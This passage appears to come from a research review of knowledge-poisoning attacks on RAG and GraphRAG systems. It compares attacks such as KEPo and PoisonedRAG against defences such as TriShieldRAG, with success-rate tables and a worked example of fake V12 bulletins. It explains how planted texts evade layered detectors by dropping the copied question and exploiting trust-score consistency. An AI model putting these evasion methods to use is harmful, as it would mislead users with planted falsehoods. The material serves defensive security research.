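None of these defences made much difference, but they weren't designed for this kind of attack. Two of them deal with commands to the model, whereas KEPo plants false statements. None checks whether a statement is true or how it fits the graph, so the table provides no evidence about how well OddBall, CAGED or a source check would work against KEPo.

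### Whether evasion makes an attack weaker

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even when attackers evade it, because making poison harder to find also makes it less effective. CleanBase's adaptive tests support this, since attackers who made their texts less similar to each other succeeded less often even with no defence in place.

Mohanty and colleagues also found that making planted texts harder to detect weakened the attack. When their attacker stopped copying the target question into the texts, the success rate against an undefended system fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA.

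AURA reports that choosing false facts at random from the plausible candidates, instead of choosing the most harmful ones, reduced the damage by 10% to 15%. An attacker who can't test candidates may therefore plant something plausible that has little effect.

Clustering methods detect repetition, so they are less likely to catch an attack that needs only one planted text. The evidence on how well a single text works is mixed. Mohanty and colleagues cite success rates of 86% to 98% for CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document per question, but these figures come from its developers' own tests. Mohanty's team tested a different kind of planted text by putting one among five retrieved texts. The attack had to pass two of their defence's three layers, and it succeeded 13% of the time. With no poison, the system still gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time.

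KEPo also plants only one text per target, compared with five for PoisonedRAG. In GraphRAG's other search mode, which starts from individual entities, KEPo succeeded 72.2% of the time on average and PoisonedRAG 40.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to PoisonedRAG, which was designed for ordinary RAG, but KEPo's result shows that an attacker can succeed against a graph system without repetition.

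In a knowledge graph, poisoned text that blends in can be more effective. When KEPo's developers removed the passages connecting the false fact to accepted ones, the attack's success rate on the story questions fell from 63.3% to 36.6% with LightRAG. They attribute KEPo's success partly to these connections, which help the false fact join the relevant part of the graph and rank higher in retrieval. The same passages are meant to make the text less surprising, so in this case the attacker doesn't have to make the attack less effective to conceal it.

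AURA's results suggest that repetition adds little in a graph. One false item per chosen node spoiled over 94% of the answers, and using four brought only marginal gains.

Limiting an attacker to one planted bulletin instead of three therefore helps mainly when many accurate documents contradict it, which may not be true for V12.

### Several detectors can miss the same lie

Adding more detectors to catch the plausible lies that existing ones miss helps much less if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

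Detectors that examine different features of a graph can still catch many of the same false facts. In AURA's results, OddBall found 10,352 false triples and the Node2Vec check found 8,321, for a combined total of 13,924 different triples. Both methods found 4,749 of these, but if they had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 340. The false facts that both caught were probably the clumsier ones. Adding the Node2Vec check to OddBall raised the detection rate by just 1.4 percentage points.

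Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG to combine three layers that examine different signals:

1. The first layer screens each document for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, such as a copy of the user's question.
2. The second gives each retrieved document a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
3. The third asks three language models from different companies to answer from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, it accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and repeats the vote once.

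The system worked well against the original PoisonedRAG texts, which contain the question. It gave no measurable protection once the attacker left the question out:

| Dataset | Defence | Success of original attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

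On Natural Questions, the first layer provided almost all of the protection against the original attack. Each planted text scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking it, and the whole score came from the copied question. The adapted attack changed only the documents' formatting, not their false claims, and all 500 texts passed.

The other two layers then failed together. The trust score is

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

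where consistency measures how much of a document's vocabulary appears in the other retrieved documents. Suppose the system retrieves three fake bulletins about V12, its data sheet and a cleaning procedure. The bulletins repeat each other, so each has a consistency of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for the data sheet. Their relevance is 0.90 and the data sheet's is 0.70. If all the documents come from unknown sources, with a provenance of 0.5, each bulletin scores 0.74 and the data sheet scores 0.54.

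If the three models disagree, the third layer discards documents from the bottom of this ranking, so it may well discard the data sheet before any bulletin. The models would then vote again with fewer sound documents. Mohanty's team found that the system also discarded a sound document on 11 of 100 questions with no planted text, because the models disagreed for harmless reasons, such as different phrasing.

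The company could have prevented the mistake by marking the data sheet as coming from a trusted source. With a provenance of 1.0, the sheet would have scored 0.77 and ranked above the bulletins. But, as with RAGShield, bulletins from a trusted account would get the same advantage and would score 0.96.

The tests were easier for TriShieldRAG than real use would be. The researchers labelled the planted texts as poisoned, which gave them a provenance score of 0.1 instead of 0.5. This lowered each text's trust score by 0.18, but the defence still failed. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because a company that could label poisoned texts as they arrived wouldn't need the defence.

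They also varied the number of planted texts among the five that the models read:

| Planted texts among five | Attack success | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five texts were false and almost every answer was wrong. The models came from different companies but were reading the same texts. A fully poisoned set of texts is as consistent as a sound one, so the models' vote can't be used to distinguish them.

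The experiments used only one retriever and one panel of models, and stronger models might do better. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. One part of the first layer, which compares each document with the rest of the store, was never switched on. The increase from 56% to 62% on Natural Questions didn't recur on HotpotQA, so the evidence that TriShieldRAG can make matters worse comes from a single dataset.

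Mohanty and colleagues conclude that layers don't fail independently when they all judge the retrieved documents as a group. They prefer RobustRAG's approach of reading each document separately, which stops a planted text from influencing how a model reads a sound one. Separate reading wouldn't be enough for V12 if the fake bulletin were the only document that mentioned oxygen.

A new layer is more useful if it relies on information that the attacker doesn't control. Type rules, CAGED and a panel of language models could all accept V12's approval because V12 resembles valves with genuine approvals. The certifier's register doesn't depend on that resemblance, and neither does a log showing that someone uploaded the bulletin at 02:10.
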